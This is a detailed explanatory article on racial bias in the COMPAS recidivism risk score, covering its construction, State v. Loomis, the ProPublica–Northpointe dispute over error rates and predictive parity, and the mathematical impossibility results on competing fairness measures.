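# Racial Bias in Recidivism Risk Scores: The COMPAS Dispute and the Causal Analysis of Direct and Indirect Discrimination

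## What is a recidivism risk score, and how does COMPAS produce one?

A recidivism risk score is a number that ranks a criminal defendant's estimated likelihood of a new arrest. To build one, statisticians use records of what officials knew about past defendants at the time, such as their age and number of earlier arrests. They follow the group for a set period, often two years, and work out which characteristics were associated with a new arrest. A new defendant's score then depends on how closely they resemble the people who were arrested again. Recidivism properly means a return to crime, but crimes that police never learn of leave no record, so researchers use rearrest, a new arrest or charge within the set period, as a stand-in. This measure is imperfect because arrests depend on policing as well as on conduct.

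The best-known score of this kind is COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its developer, Northpointe, compared the method to car insurance in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). Insurers observe which kinds of driver have the most accidents and set premiums to match. The method's main limitation is that it cannot identify which individuals will reoffend, just as an insurer does not know which of its young drivers will crash. A tool may correctly predict that 40 of 100 released people will reoffend but not which 40, as the news site Route Fifty (2025) explained in a report on parole in Louisiana.

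Officials use risk scores at several points in the criminal process. The earliest is bail, when a judge decides whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. Broward County, Florida, whose data underlie most of the dispute over racial bias, used COMPAS mainly for this decision. Probation and parole departments first used risk scores to plan supervision and treatment, and courts later adopted them for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). By 2016, Kentucky, for example, required sentencing judges to consider them. Parole boards across the country also use them. Since 2024, Louisiana has used a score called TIGER as the sole measure of parole eligibility. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, reported that no other state lets a score automatically bar prisoners from the parole process.

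### From questionnaire to score

COMPAS dates from the late 1990s (Northpointe's guide puts the first version in 1998, while a later company article, equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*, puts it in 1996). The software estimates risk and identifies "needs", meaning problems such as addiction or unstable housing that a treatment programme might address. Both use a questionnaire with 137 items, according to Severson (2026) in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*. Staff fill it in from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Race is not one of the questions, as Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) acknowledged in *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica article that began the dispute.

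Most of the 137 items have no bearing on the recidivism score. When an article in the journal *Science Advances* described COMPAS in January 2018 as a model with 137 inputs, the company objected. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, issued under the name that Northpointe had by then adopted, it replied that the great majority of the items measure needs and that the risk assessment has six inputs only. It did not list the six. A technical report that Northpointe published in 2016 had named seven for the general recidivism scale:

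- criminal involvement
- drug problems
- age at assessment
- age at first adjudication, the first time a court ruled on an offence by the person
- number of prior arrests
- arrest rate
- a vocational and educational scale, which covers trouble with work and schooling

Some of these are small scales that add up several answers, so the general recidivism score draws on 25 questionnaire items, according to the guide. Severson lists five inputs for a separate violent recidivism score: history of violence, history of noncompliance, vocational and educational problems, current age, and age at first arrest. Race is on neither list. But several of the inputs, especially prior arrests, may differ on average between racial groups, so leaving race out of the formula does not guarantee equal scores.

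The general recidivism scale is a linear equation. In outline,

$$R = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

where each $x$ is the defendant's value on one input, each $b$ is the weight of that input, and $R$ is the raw score. Northpointe has published the variables but treats the weights as proprietary. An outsider can know that prior arrests enter the score without knowing how much a fifth arrest adds to it.

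Judges and probation officers work with a decile, a rank from 1 to 10, rather than the raw score. The software assigns the decile by comparing the raw score with those of a norm group, a reference population of offenders who have already taken the assessment. The tenth of the norm group with the lowest raw scores defines decile 1, the next tenth decile 2, and so on. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In the composite norm group of 7,381 people described in Northpointe's guide, raw scores on the general scale ran from −2.84 to 1.87. A defendant with a raw score of −0.5 would be in decile 4, which is low risk. One with −0.3 would be in decile 5, which is medium, and anything above 0.2 would count as high. The medium band covers only about 0.6 of a point on a raw scale nearly five points wide, so fairly small differences in the answers can move someone near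 the middle from one band to another.

A decile ranks a person's risk against that of a norm group. A score of 4 means that about 60 percent of the group looks riskier and 30 percent less risky, not that the person has a 40 percent chance of rearrest. Each agency chooses among eight norm groups, which separate men from women and, if the agency wishes, prison and parole, jail, and probation populations. The same answers can therefore yield different deciles at different agencies. Northpointe warned in the guide that if the norm group consisted of highly violent offenders, a low decile for violence would not necessarily indicate low risk.

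The usual measure of how well a risk score ranks people is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. In Northpointe's summary of seven outcome studies in Michigan, New York and California, the AUCs for its two recidivism scales are between 0.65 and 0.74, depending on the outcome and the sample. These values are well above chance but still leave room for many errors.

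### COMPAS in 2026

Northpointe was one of several firms that combined to form equivant. The business now trades as equivant Supervision and Pretrial, and the product containing COMPAS is still called the Northpointe Suite, according to CPOC's *equivant Supervision and Pretrial*, a company profile on the website of California's chief probation officers. Estimates of its reach vary. Severson refers to hundreds of jurisdictions. An undated company page, equivant's *Let’s Connect the Dots*, counts more than 100 supervision, inmate-classification and assessment systems, with customers including the corrections departments of seven states.

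Wisconsin uses COMPAS heavily. Staff there completed 29,181 assessments in the year to June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). The department uses the risk levels to help decide how closely an agent supervises someone, who gets priority for a treatment programme, and how to respond to violations. At the jail that Severson studied, in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, staff instead run COMPAS within 72 hours of admission to choose a custody level, and the outcome of interest is misconduct inside the jail.

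### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin ruling of July 2016 set out how a sentencing judge may use a COMPAS score. The defendant, Eric Loomis, had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The presentence report, which gives the judge background information, included COMPAS charts that put him at high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent. The trial judge cited the assessment as one reason for ruling out probation and imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

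Loomis argued that this violated due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, because the sentencing court had relied on statistics about groups instead of judging him as an individual, and because COMPAS took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it answered that Loomis could see his scores and check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record, including an entry for 12 earlier arrests. This addresses only half of the complaint, because a defendant who can correct a wrong number of arrests still cannot dispute the weight that the formula gives to arrests. The court largely shared Loomis's concern about group data, and held that a score may inform a sentence but may not be the determinative factor. On sex, it accepted that treating men and women separately makes the predictions more accurate.

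A judge in Wisconsin may consider a COMPAS score when diverting a low-risk offender from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, or setting the terms of probation or supervision. The judge may not use the score to decide whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and must give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because a judge who finds that someone cannot live safely under supervision will often send that person to prison.

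The court also required a written notice in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS assessment. Besides these limits on use, the notice has to tell the judge that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores rest on group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk
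- the comparison is with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and tools of this kind need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments' decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing

The third warning drew in part on ProPublica's analysis, published seven weeks before the ruling. The court did not have to rule on racial bias because Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, and the justices said they could not evaluate the reliability of the research on either side.

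### Counting a score's errors

Evaluating that research requires four quantities, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose 100 defendants receive COMPAS scores, and two years later a researcher checks which of them have been arrested again. The researcher groups medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk (5 to 10) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
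| Low risk (1 to 4) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group with a new arrest (40 of 100, or 40 percent). The *false positive rate* is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk rating (20 of 60, or about 33 percent). The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low rating (10 of 40, or 25 percent). The *positive predictive value* is the share of people with a higher-risk rating who had a new arrest (30 of 50, or 60 percent).

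The 20 people with a higher-risk rating and no new arrest are both a third of everyone who was not rearrested and 40 percent of everyone rated higher risk. A defendant who will not be rearrested has reason to care about the first fraction, while the second is more useful to a judge who sees a score of 7 and cannot yet know whether the defendant will be rearrested. All of these figures except the base rate also depend on which scores the researcher counts as higher risk. If only scores of 8 to 10 counted, some of the 20 false positives would probably disappear, and some of the 30 correct warnings would become false negatives.

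A fairness audit compares figures like these between groups. In an outside audit, the people making the comparison neither built the score nor use it. The standard example is ProPublica's, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters filed a public records request with the Broward County Sheriff's Office and obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were assessed at the pretrial stage and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's public criminal records to see who was arrested again within two years. They then made a table like the one above for black defendants and another for white defendants.

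An auditor can do all of this without the secret weights, using only each person's score, race and later record. The resulting tables can show a gap between two groups but not how it arose. ProPublica found that black defendants with no new arrest were far more likely than their white counterparts to have had a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison.

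## What did ProPublica find, and how did Northpointe answer?

*Machine Bias* appeared on 23 May 2016 and opened with two petty thefts in Broward County. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanours on her record, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. COMPAS scored her 8, which is high risk. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS scored him 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Two cases that reporters picked for their contrast cannot establish a pattern, since even a score with an AUC of 0.7 wrongly ranks roughly three in ten pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. Angwin and colleagues counted errors across thousands of defendants to show a pattern.

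### ProPublica's count

ProPublica counted the scores' errors among the 7,214 of 11,757 pretrial defendants whose records covered a full two years after the score. The reporters used the sheriff's classification of each person's race. They counted a new arrest if it was for a criminal offence, came after the crime that led to the score, and ended in a jail booking. They left out traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court date. Matching people by name and date of birth produced some false matches, and a check of 400 random cases found an error rate of 3.75 percent.

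With medium and high scores merged into "higher risk", the counts for the two groups are:

| Black defendants | Low risk (1 to 4) | Higher risk (5 to 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

| White defendants | Low risk (1 to 4) | Higher risk (5 to 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
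| New arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| Total | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

ProPublica calculated error rates along the rows of the tables, which group defendants by whether they were arrested again. Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a higher-risk rating, a false positive rate of 44.9 percent. For white defendants, the rate was 23.5 percent (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. COMPAS had given a low rating to 461 of the 966 white defendants with a new arrest (47.7 percent) and to 532 of the 1,901 black defendants with one (28.0 percent).

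The overall error rate was similar in the two groups. Adding the false positives and false negatives in each table gives 1,337 errors among black defendants (36 percent of the group) and 810 among white defendants (33 percent). But false positives made up 60 percent of the errors about black defendants and 43 percent of those about white defendants.

The separate score for violent recidivism showed the same pattern, with false positive rates of 38 percent for black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. Angwin and colleagues also called that score "remarkably unreliable", because only 20 percent of the people it rated higher risk had a new arrest for a violent crime. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because only 11 percent of the whole sample had such an arrest. The figure was 8 percent among people rated low risk, so those rated higher risk were about two and a half times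 as likely to be arrested for a violent crime.

### Northpointe's reading of the same tables

Northpointe published its formal answer, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, on 8 July 2016. The company rejected the finding of bias, and in a web summary, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, it said ProPublica had used the wrong statistics. The statistics it considered correct are calculated within each risk rating, down the columns of the tables.

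Among defendants rated higher risk, 805 of 2,174 black defendants (37 percent) and 349 of 854 white defendants (41 percent) had no new arrest. Among those rated low risk, 532 of 1,522 black defendants (35 percent) and 461 of 1,600 white defendants (29 percent) had a new arrest. Northpointe usually reported the higher-risk group's results as positive predictive values, the percentage who were rearrested, which were 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. It called the difference slight and concluded that COMPAS met the standard of predictive parity, under which a rating implies the same chance of rearrest in every group.

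*Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (Hamilton, 2019), a law review article, examined the reasoning on both sides. Northpointe considered the row figures "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency" because an official cannot yet know who will reoffend. It called these figures "model errors" and the column figures "target population errors". Hamilton found neither term in the company's earlier publications on COMPAS.

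The practical argument concerns what an official needs when reading one person's score. False positive rates may still be useful for judging the tool once the outcomes are known. ProPublica answered that the tool looks different to the defendants it wrongly classifies. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

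Northpointe also complained, with some basis, that ProPublica had presented one kind of error as if it were the other. A table in Angwin and colleagues listed the figures of 44.9 and 23.5 percent under the label "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend". A reader could easily take this to mean that 44.9 percent of the black defendants labelled higher risk did not reoffend, when the correct figure is 37 percent. ProPublica denied the charge in its technical response, but its companion article for general readers made this mistake. The article reported that 45 percent of black higher-risk defendants had been misclassified, and it described the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest as people in the higher-risk category. With the correct denominators, the share of higher-risk ratings that were wrong is slightly larger for white defendants than for black defendants.

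Northpointe's own measures differ slightly between black and white defendants. Hamilton tested both gaps on a subset of the same data and found them statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce gaps that large. In both cases, black defendants had a new arrest somewhat more often than white defendants with the same rating, so by the standard of predictive parity the ratings slightly understated the risk of black defendants relative to white ones.

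### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Northpointe's second objection was that ProPublica had ignored base rates. In the tables above, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. If a score tracks the chance of rearrest, the group with the higher base rate will have more high scores, even among members who are never arrested again. Northpointe therefore described the gap in error rates as a natural consequence of applying unbiased rules to groups with different distributions of scores. The reporters agreed that more black defendants would be expected in the higher-risk category, but said this was "not the whole story".

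They gave two technical answers. The first was a regression, a statistical model in which black defendants were more likely to get a higher score even after adjustment for rearrest, criminal history, age and sex. The second was the likelihood ratio, which compares how often people with a new arrest and people without one get a higher-risk rating. The ratio is 1.61 for black defendants (72.0 percent divided by 44.9 percent) and 2.23 for white defendants (52.3 percent divided by 23.5 percent), so a higher-risk rating is stronger evidence of a new arrest for a white defendant than for a black one.

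From this ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score. That does not follow, and ProPublica's own figures of 63 and 59 percent contradict it. A likelihood ratio measures how far a rating should move an estimate from its starting point, and the two groups start from different points. Multiplying each group's overall odds of a new arrest by its likelihood ratio gives the odds among people rated higher risk:

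$$\text{Black: } \frac{1901}{1795} \times 1.61 \approx 1.70 \qquad\qquad \text{White: } \frac{966}{1488} \times 2.23 \approx 1.45$$

Odds of 1.70 to 1 equal a probability of 63 percent, and odds of 1.45 to 1 equal 59 percent. The rating raises the odds more for white defendants, but not enough to offset their lower base rate.

ProPublica also compared the share of each group that COMPAS rated higher-risk with the share that had a new arrest. Among black defendants, 59 percent were rated higher-risk and 51 percent had a new arrest. Among white defendants, the figures were 35 percent and 39 percent. The reporters concluded that the software overestimated the risk of black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. Hamilton likewise treats these figures as a failure of calibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed rates.

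A COMPAS score is a rank, so the comparison fails because it treats a score of 5 or more as a forecast that the person will be arrested. Suppose 100 people each have a 60 percent chance of a new arrest and a tool correctly rates all of them higher risk. About 60 will be arrested, and the roughly 40 who are not are no evidence that the tool exaggerated anyone's risk. The figures do show that a single cut point divided the two groups very differently.

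### Where to draw the line

Northpointe also argued that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as higher risk. The reporters replied that, according to Northpointe's own guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. They had also tried a stricter definition that counted only scores of 8 to 10 as higher risk. The false positive rates fell to 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, a ratio of about three to one.

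In September 2016, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a separate critique of ProPublica, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in a journal of the federal probation service. They argued that an analyst using three risk bands should report results for both possible cut points. They did so for 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data, a somewhat smaller sample than the one in the tables above.

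| Scores counted as higher risk | False positive rate, black | False positive rate, white | False negative rate, black | False negative rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 42% | 22% | 28% | 50% |
| 8 to 10 | 14% | 5% | 62% | 80% |

Each side can find support in this table. Raising the cutoff to 8 reduces the gap in false positive rates from 20 percentage points to 9, so Northpointe was right that the merged category produces many more false positives. But the Black false positive rate goes from about twice the white rate to nearly three times, so ProPublica was right that the disparity does not depend on the merging. At the higher cutoff, COMPAS also misses four out of five white defendants who are later rearrested. Flores and colleagues described the result as a somewhat different pattern, but the disparities in false positives and false negatives keep the same direction at both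 cutoffs.

Northpointe also objected that the scores in the data might rest on different norm groups, the reference populations used to convert raw scores into deciles. If so, the raw score separating low from medium risk would differ between defendants. ProPublica answered that it had used the labels COMPAS actually assigned. That is a good answer for a study of how the ratings worked in Broward County, where those labels were in use, but it would be less adequate for a study of the formula itself.

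### Equal ranking accuracy

Northpointe's other main finding, which it called "accuracy equity", does not depend on any one cut point. The company calculated the AUC of the general recidivism score separately for each group and got 0.69 for both. This means that within each group, the score correctly ranked about 69 percent of pairs of one person with a new arrest and one without.

The AUC takes its name from a graph, the ROC curve. For every possible cut point, an analyst plots the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool rates higher risk (the true positive rate) against the share of people without one whom it rates higher risk (the false positive rate). Joining the points gives a curve, and the AUC is the area beneath it. The counts in Flores and colleagues supply two points for each group:

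| | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| White, scores 8 to 10 | 5% | 20% |
| Black, scores 8 to 10 | 14% | 38% |
| White, scores 5 to 10 | 22% | 50% |
| Black, scores 5 to 10 | 42% | 72% |

The four points, read from top to bottom, lie close to a single rising curve, which is why the areas are nearly the same. But the same cut point falls further along the curve for black defendants than for white ones, producing both more correct warnings and more false alarms. Equal AUCs are therefore compatible with the error rates that ProPublica reported. They show that COMPAS sorts people equally well within each group, but show little about how a fixed threshold affects the two groups.

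ProPublica objected that Northpointe had drawn smoothed curves even though the deciles are whole numbers, and that the smoothing hid differences between the groups. It did not dispute that the overall ranking accuracy was similar. In its methodology, ProPublica had reported a related measure that allows for different follow-up times, which was 62.5 percent for white defendants and 62.3 percent for black defendants.

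Hamilton found a contradiction in Northpointe's use of the AUC. The company dismissed false positive and false negative rates as evidence about bias, then defended COMPAS with a statistic calculated entirely from those rates. Northpointe could reply that the AUC summarises all cut points, while ProPublica's rates depend on one. But in the 2017 edition of its practitioners' guide, the company cited similar false positive and true positive rates across groups in a California county as evidence of fairness, which is harder to explain.

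### The rejoinder by Flores and colleagues

Flores and colleagues said that they were not advocating COMPAS and did not endorse the use of risk scores at sentencing. They worried that a poorly supported charge of bias would turn policymakers against all such tools, at a time when the tools might help to reduce imprisonment.

One of their criticisms was that ProPublica had tested the score on the wrong people. Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after a conviction, but the Broward sample consisted of defendants awaiting trial. This is not a strong criticism of ProPublica, because the county used the scores mainly for pretrial defendants. Flores and colleagues chose not to examine the county's practice and used the same sample for their own test.

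That test came from educational and psychological testing, where a difference in average scores is not in itself evidence of bias. A test is biased in this sense if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. As a first check, Flores and colleagues compared rearrest within each band:

| COMPAS band | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
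| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

They then fitted a logistic regression, an equation for the odds of a new arrest. Leaving out age and sex, which they also included, it has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,s + c\,r + d\,(s \times r)$$

where $p$ is the probability of a new arrest, $s$ is the decile score, and $r$ is 1 for a black defendant and 0 for a white one. If $c$ differs from zero, black and white defendants with the same score have different odds of rearrest. If $d$ differs from zero, an extra decile means more for one group than for the other.

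Each extra decile multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.30. In a version without the last term, being black multiplied them by 1.09, which was not statistically significant. Adding the last term made almost no difference to the prediction. Flores and colleagues concluded that defendants with the same score were roughly equally likely to be rearrested, whatever their race. Hamilton repeated the test without age and sex and found a statistically significant multiplier of 1.14 for race. By the testing profession's standard, her result counts as bias in favour of black defendants, because the score underestimates their odds of rearrest relative to those of white defendants. The two estimates are close, and neither is evidence that COMPAS overstates the chance of rearrest for black defendants at a given score.

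ProPublica had run a similar check but interpreted the result differently. In its analysis, high-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for black defendants was 2.99. The reporters concluded that the score performed differently by race. Flores and colleagues fairly objected that the difference just missed the usual threshold of statistical significance, even with a sample of more than 10,000 people, and that a sample of this size calls for a stricter threshold. The table of bands may explain such a difference, since the groups differ most in the low band, where black defendants had more new arrests than white defendants with the same rating.

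Flores and colleagues went further than their test allows when they attributed the gap in average scores to "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", because their data measure recidivism by new arrests. Elsewhere in the article, they acknowledged that racial differences in rearrest reflect the criminal justice system as well as defendants' behaviour.

### The counts

In August 2016 a data scientist posting as abegong (2016) on GitHub asked Jeff Larson of ProPublica whether "bias" meant that COMPAS was statistically biased, or that it was unfair without being statistically biased. He thought that the two sides were talking past each other and that ProPublica had never defined the word. Larson referred him to the published articles. Larson had already pointed out that tables in Northpointe's own report showed a higher false positive rate for black defendants at a cut point of 5.

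Northpointe did not deny that gap, and ProPublica had already printed the similar predictive values in its methodology. In 2016 both sides used the same file and accepted the same counts, including 805 black defendants whom COMPAS had rated higher risk but who had no new arrest. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, while Northpointe divided it by the 2,174 black defendants rated higher risk. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later identified a data-processing error in the file. The error changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

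## Why can the two sides' measures of fairness not both be met?

In 2016, four groups of researchers working separately concluded that no risk score could meet both Northpointe's and ProPublica's measures of fairness while black and white defendants had different base rates of reoffending, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had hoped to reduce false positives without changing the positive predictive value, but when he and two colleagues tried this with the Broward County data, they found that they could not. A two-by-two table is enough to show the arithmetic behind this conflict.

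### Chouldechova's identity

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Chouldechova (2017) expressed the false positive rate (FPR) in terms of the base rate $p$, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR). The derivation takes three steps, shown here with the counts for black defendants in Broward County.

Among $N$ defendants, $pN$ have a new arrest. A share $1-\text{FNR}$ of them had a higher-risk rating, which gives the number of true positives:

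$$TP = (1-\text{FNR})\,pN \qquad\qquad 0.720 \times 1{,}901 \approx 1{,}369$$

Among people with a higher-risk rating, true and false positives stand in the ratio PPV to $1-\text{PPV}$. The number of false positives is therefore

$$FP = TP \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \qquad\qquad 1{,}369 \times 0.588 \approx 805$$

Dividing by the number of people with no new arrest, $(1-p)N$, turns this count into a rate. For black defendants it is 805 divided by 1,795, or about 45 percent. Putting the steps together, $N$ cancels and leaves

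$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The equation holds for any such table, because it only restates the definitions. The Broward counts give these values:

| | Base rate | p/(1−p) | (1−PPV)/PPV | 1−FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 51% | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 39% | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

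If a score satisfies predictive parity, so that PPV is the same for both groups, and the false negative rates are also equal, then the last two factors are identical. The false positive rates must then differ in the same proportion as the first factor. With the Broward base rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The two rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the rating produces no false positives. The Broward base rates are somewhat inflated by a data-processing error, and Barenstein found that correcting it lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The conflict remains as long as the corrected rates still differ between the groups.

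To see how much the base rate matters, keep the black group's PPV and false negative rate and substitute the white base rate:

$$0.649 \times 0.588 \times 0.720 \approx 0.27$$

If we put the white group's base rate into the formula and keep the black group's PPV and false negative rate, the black group's false positive rate falls from about 45 percent to about 27 percent, close to the white group's 23 percent. If we instead put the black group's base rate into the formula with the white group's PPV and false negative rate, the white group's false positive rate rises to 38 percent. The difference in base rates thus accounts for roughly 15 to 17 points of the 21-point gap, depending on which group supplies the other figures. These calculations hold the PPV and false negative rate fixed, but both would probably change at the same cut point if fewer black defendants were arrested again.

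COMPAS did not quite satisfy predictive parity, and this narrowed the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported. If the PPV for black defendants had been 59 percent, as it was for white defendants, and the false negative rates had stayed the same, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been 53 percent.

The same conflict arises if the error rates start out equal. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses a hypothetical group of 1,000 women on parole, half of whom fail, and a tool whose false positive and false negative rates are both 40 percent. The tool's predictions of failure are right 60 percent of the time. The paper then doubles the number of failures to make a table for men, keeping both error rates the same. For men, predictions of failure are right 75 percent of the time, but predictions of success are wrong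 57 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for women.

### Choosing which measure to give up

A designer cannot set the base rate but can choose which measure will differ between the groups. One option is to keep PPV equal and equalize the false positive rates by letting the false negative rates diverge. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would then have to miss about 70 percent of the black defendants who are arrested again, compared with 28 percent in the actual data. She thought it better, in at least some cases, to give up equal PPV, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

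ProPublica reported that when she reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups, the PPV stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for black defendants. The article described this as a rise in accuracy, which is misleading. If the error rates for black defendants exactly matched those for white defendants, there would be about 380 fewer false positives among black defendants and about 375 more false negatives, so the total number of errors would hardly change. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs a needlessly harsh decision against a missed warning.

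### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns a rating with two values. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: among the members of each group with a score of 0.6, 60 percent have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score.
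- *Balance for the negative class*: people with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration is a finer version of Northpointe's standard, and the two balance conditions generalise ProPublica's. The theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

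The proof is short. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to its number of new arrests, so the average score equals the base rate $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of people with no new arrest and $y$ the average score of people with one. Then

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

Balance requires both groups to have the same $x$ and the same $y$. But each base rate gives a different line, and two such lines meet only at $x=0$ and $y=1$, where everyone who will be arrested scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. With the Broward base rates, a $y$ of 0.6 requires an $x$ of 0.42 for black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants.

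When base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three conditions, but not every score does. Assigning everyone the base rate always satisfies them, but it doesn't distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people. When base rates differ, statistical parity doesn't work as a compromise either, because calibration makes each group's average score equal to its own base rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem assumes that scores are probabilities, which COMPAS deciles are not, but later work has relaxed this kind of assumption. Stewart and colleagues (2024) showed that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration, according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a paper on checklists of fairness criteria.

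Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how large the violations must be. Their identity covers any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

$$\text{imbalance} + \text{miscalibration} = \text{MSE} \times \big[P(\text{black}\mid\text{arrest}) - P(\text{black}\mid\text{no arrest})\big]$$

Imbalance is the gap in scores between black and white people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the gap in outcomes between black and white people with the same score. Both are weighted averages, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. The mean squared error measures how far the scores are from the outcomes. In Broward County, black people made up 66 percent of those with a new arrest and 55 percent of those without one. For the two-way COMPAS rating, the formula assigns about 56 percent of the total to imbalance, which was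 ProPublica's complaint, and 44 percent to miscalibration.

A more accurate score reduces total unfairness, but an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can reduce one kind of unfairness only by increasing the other. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness adjustments to models trained on the COMPAS data, reducing one kind tended to increase another, and total unfairness grew because the models became less accurate.

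### The argument from risk distributions

None of these results shows which measure matters more. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) largely sided with Northpointe on this point in a newspaper article that October, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. They argued that a score of 7 should mean the same thing for everyone. In Broward County it nearly did, since 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of black defendants with that score reoffended. They developed the case against error rates as a measure of fairness in two later papers.

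The argument extends Northpointe's objection about base rates. Each defendant has a risk, which is the probability that they will commit a new offence given what officials know about them. The average risk in a group is the group's base rate. If a court detains everyone above a certain risk, that threshold and the distribution of risk within the group together determine the group's false positive rate.

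Two groups can therefore have different false positive rates even when their base rates are equal. Imagine that a court detains people whose risk is above 50 percent:

| | Risks of the 100 members | Expected new arrests | Detained | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 people at 20%, 50 at 60% | 40 | 50 | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Group B | 100 people at 40% | 40 | 0 | 0 of 60 (0%) |

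Everyone faces the same rule, and the risk estimates are correct. The false positive rates differ only because the members of group A differ more from one another. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Whether a court discriminates depends on the threshold it applies to people at the margin, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it.

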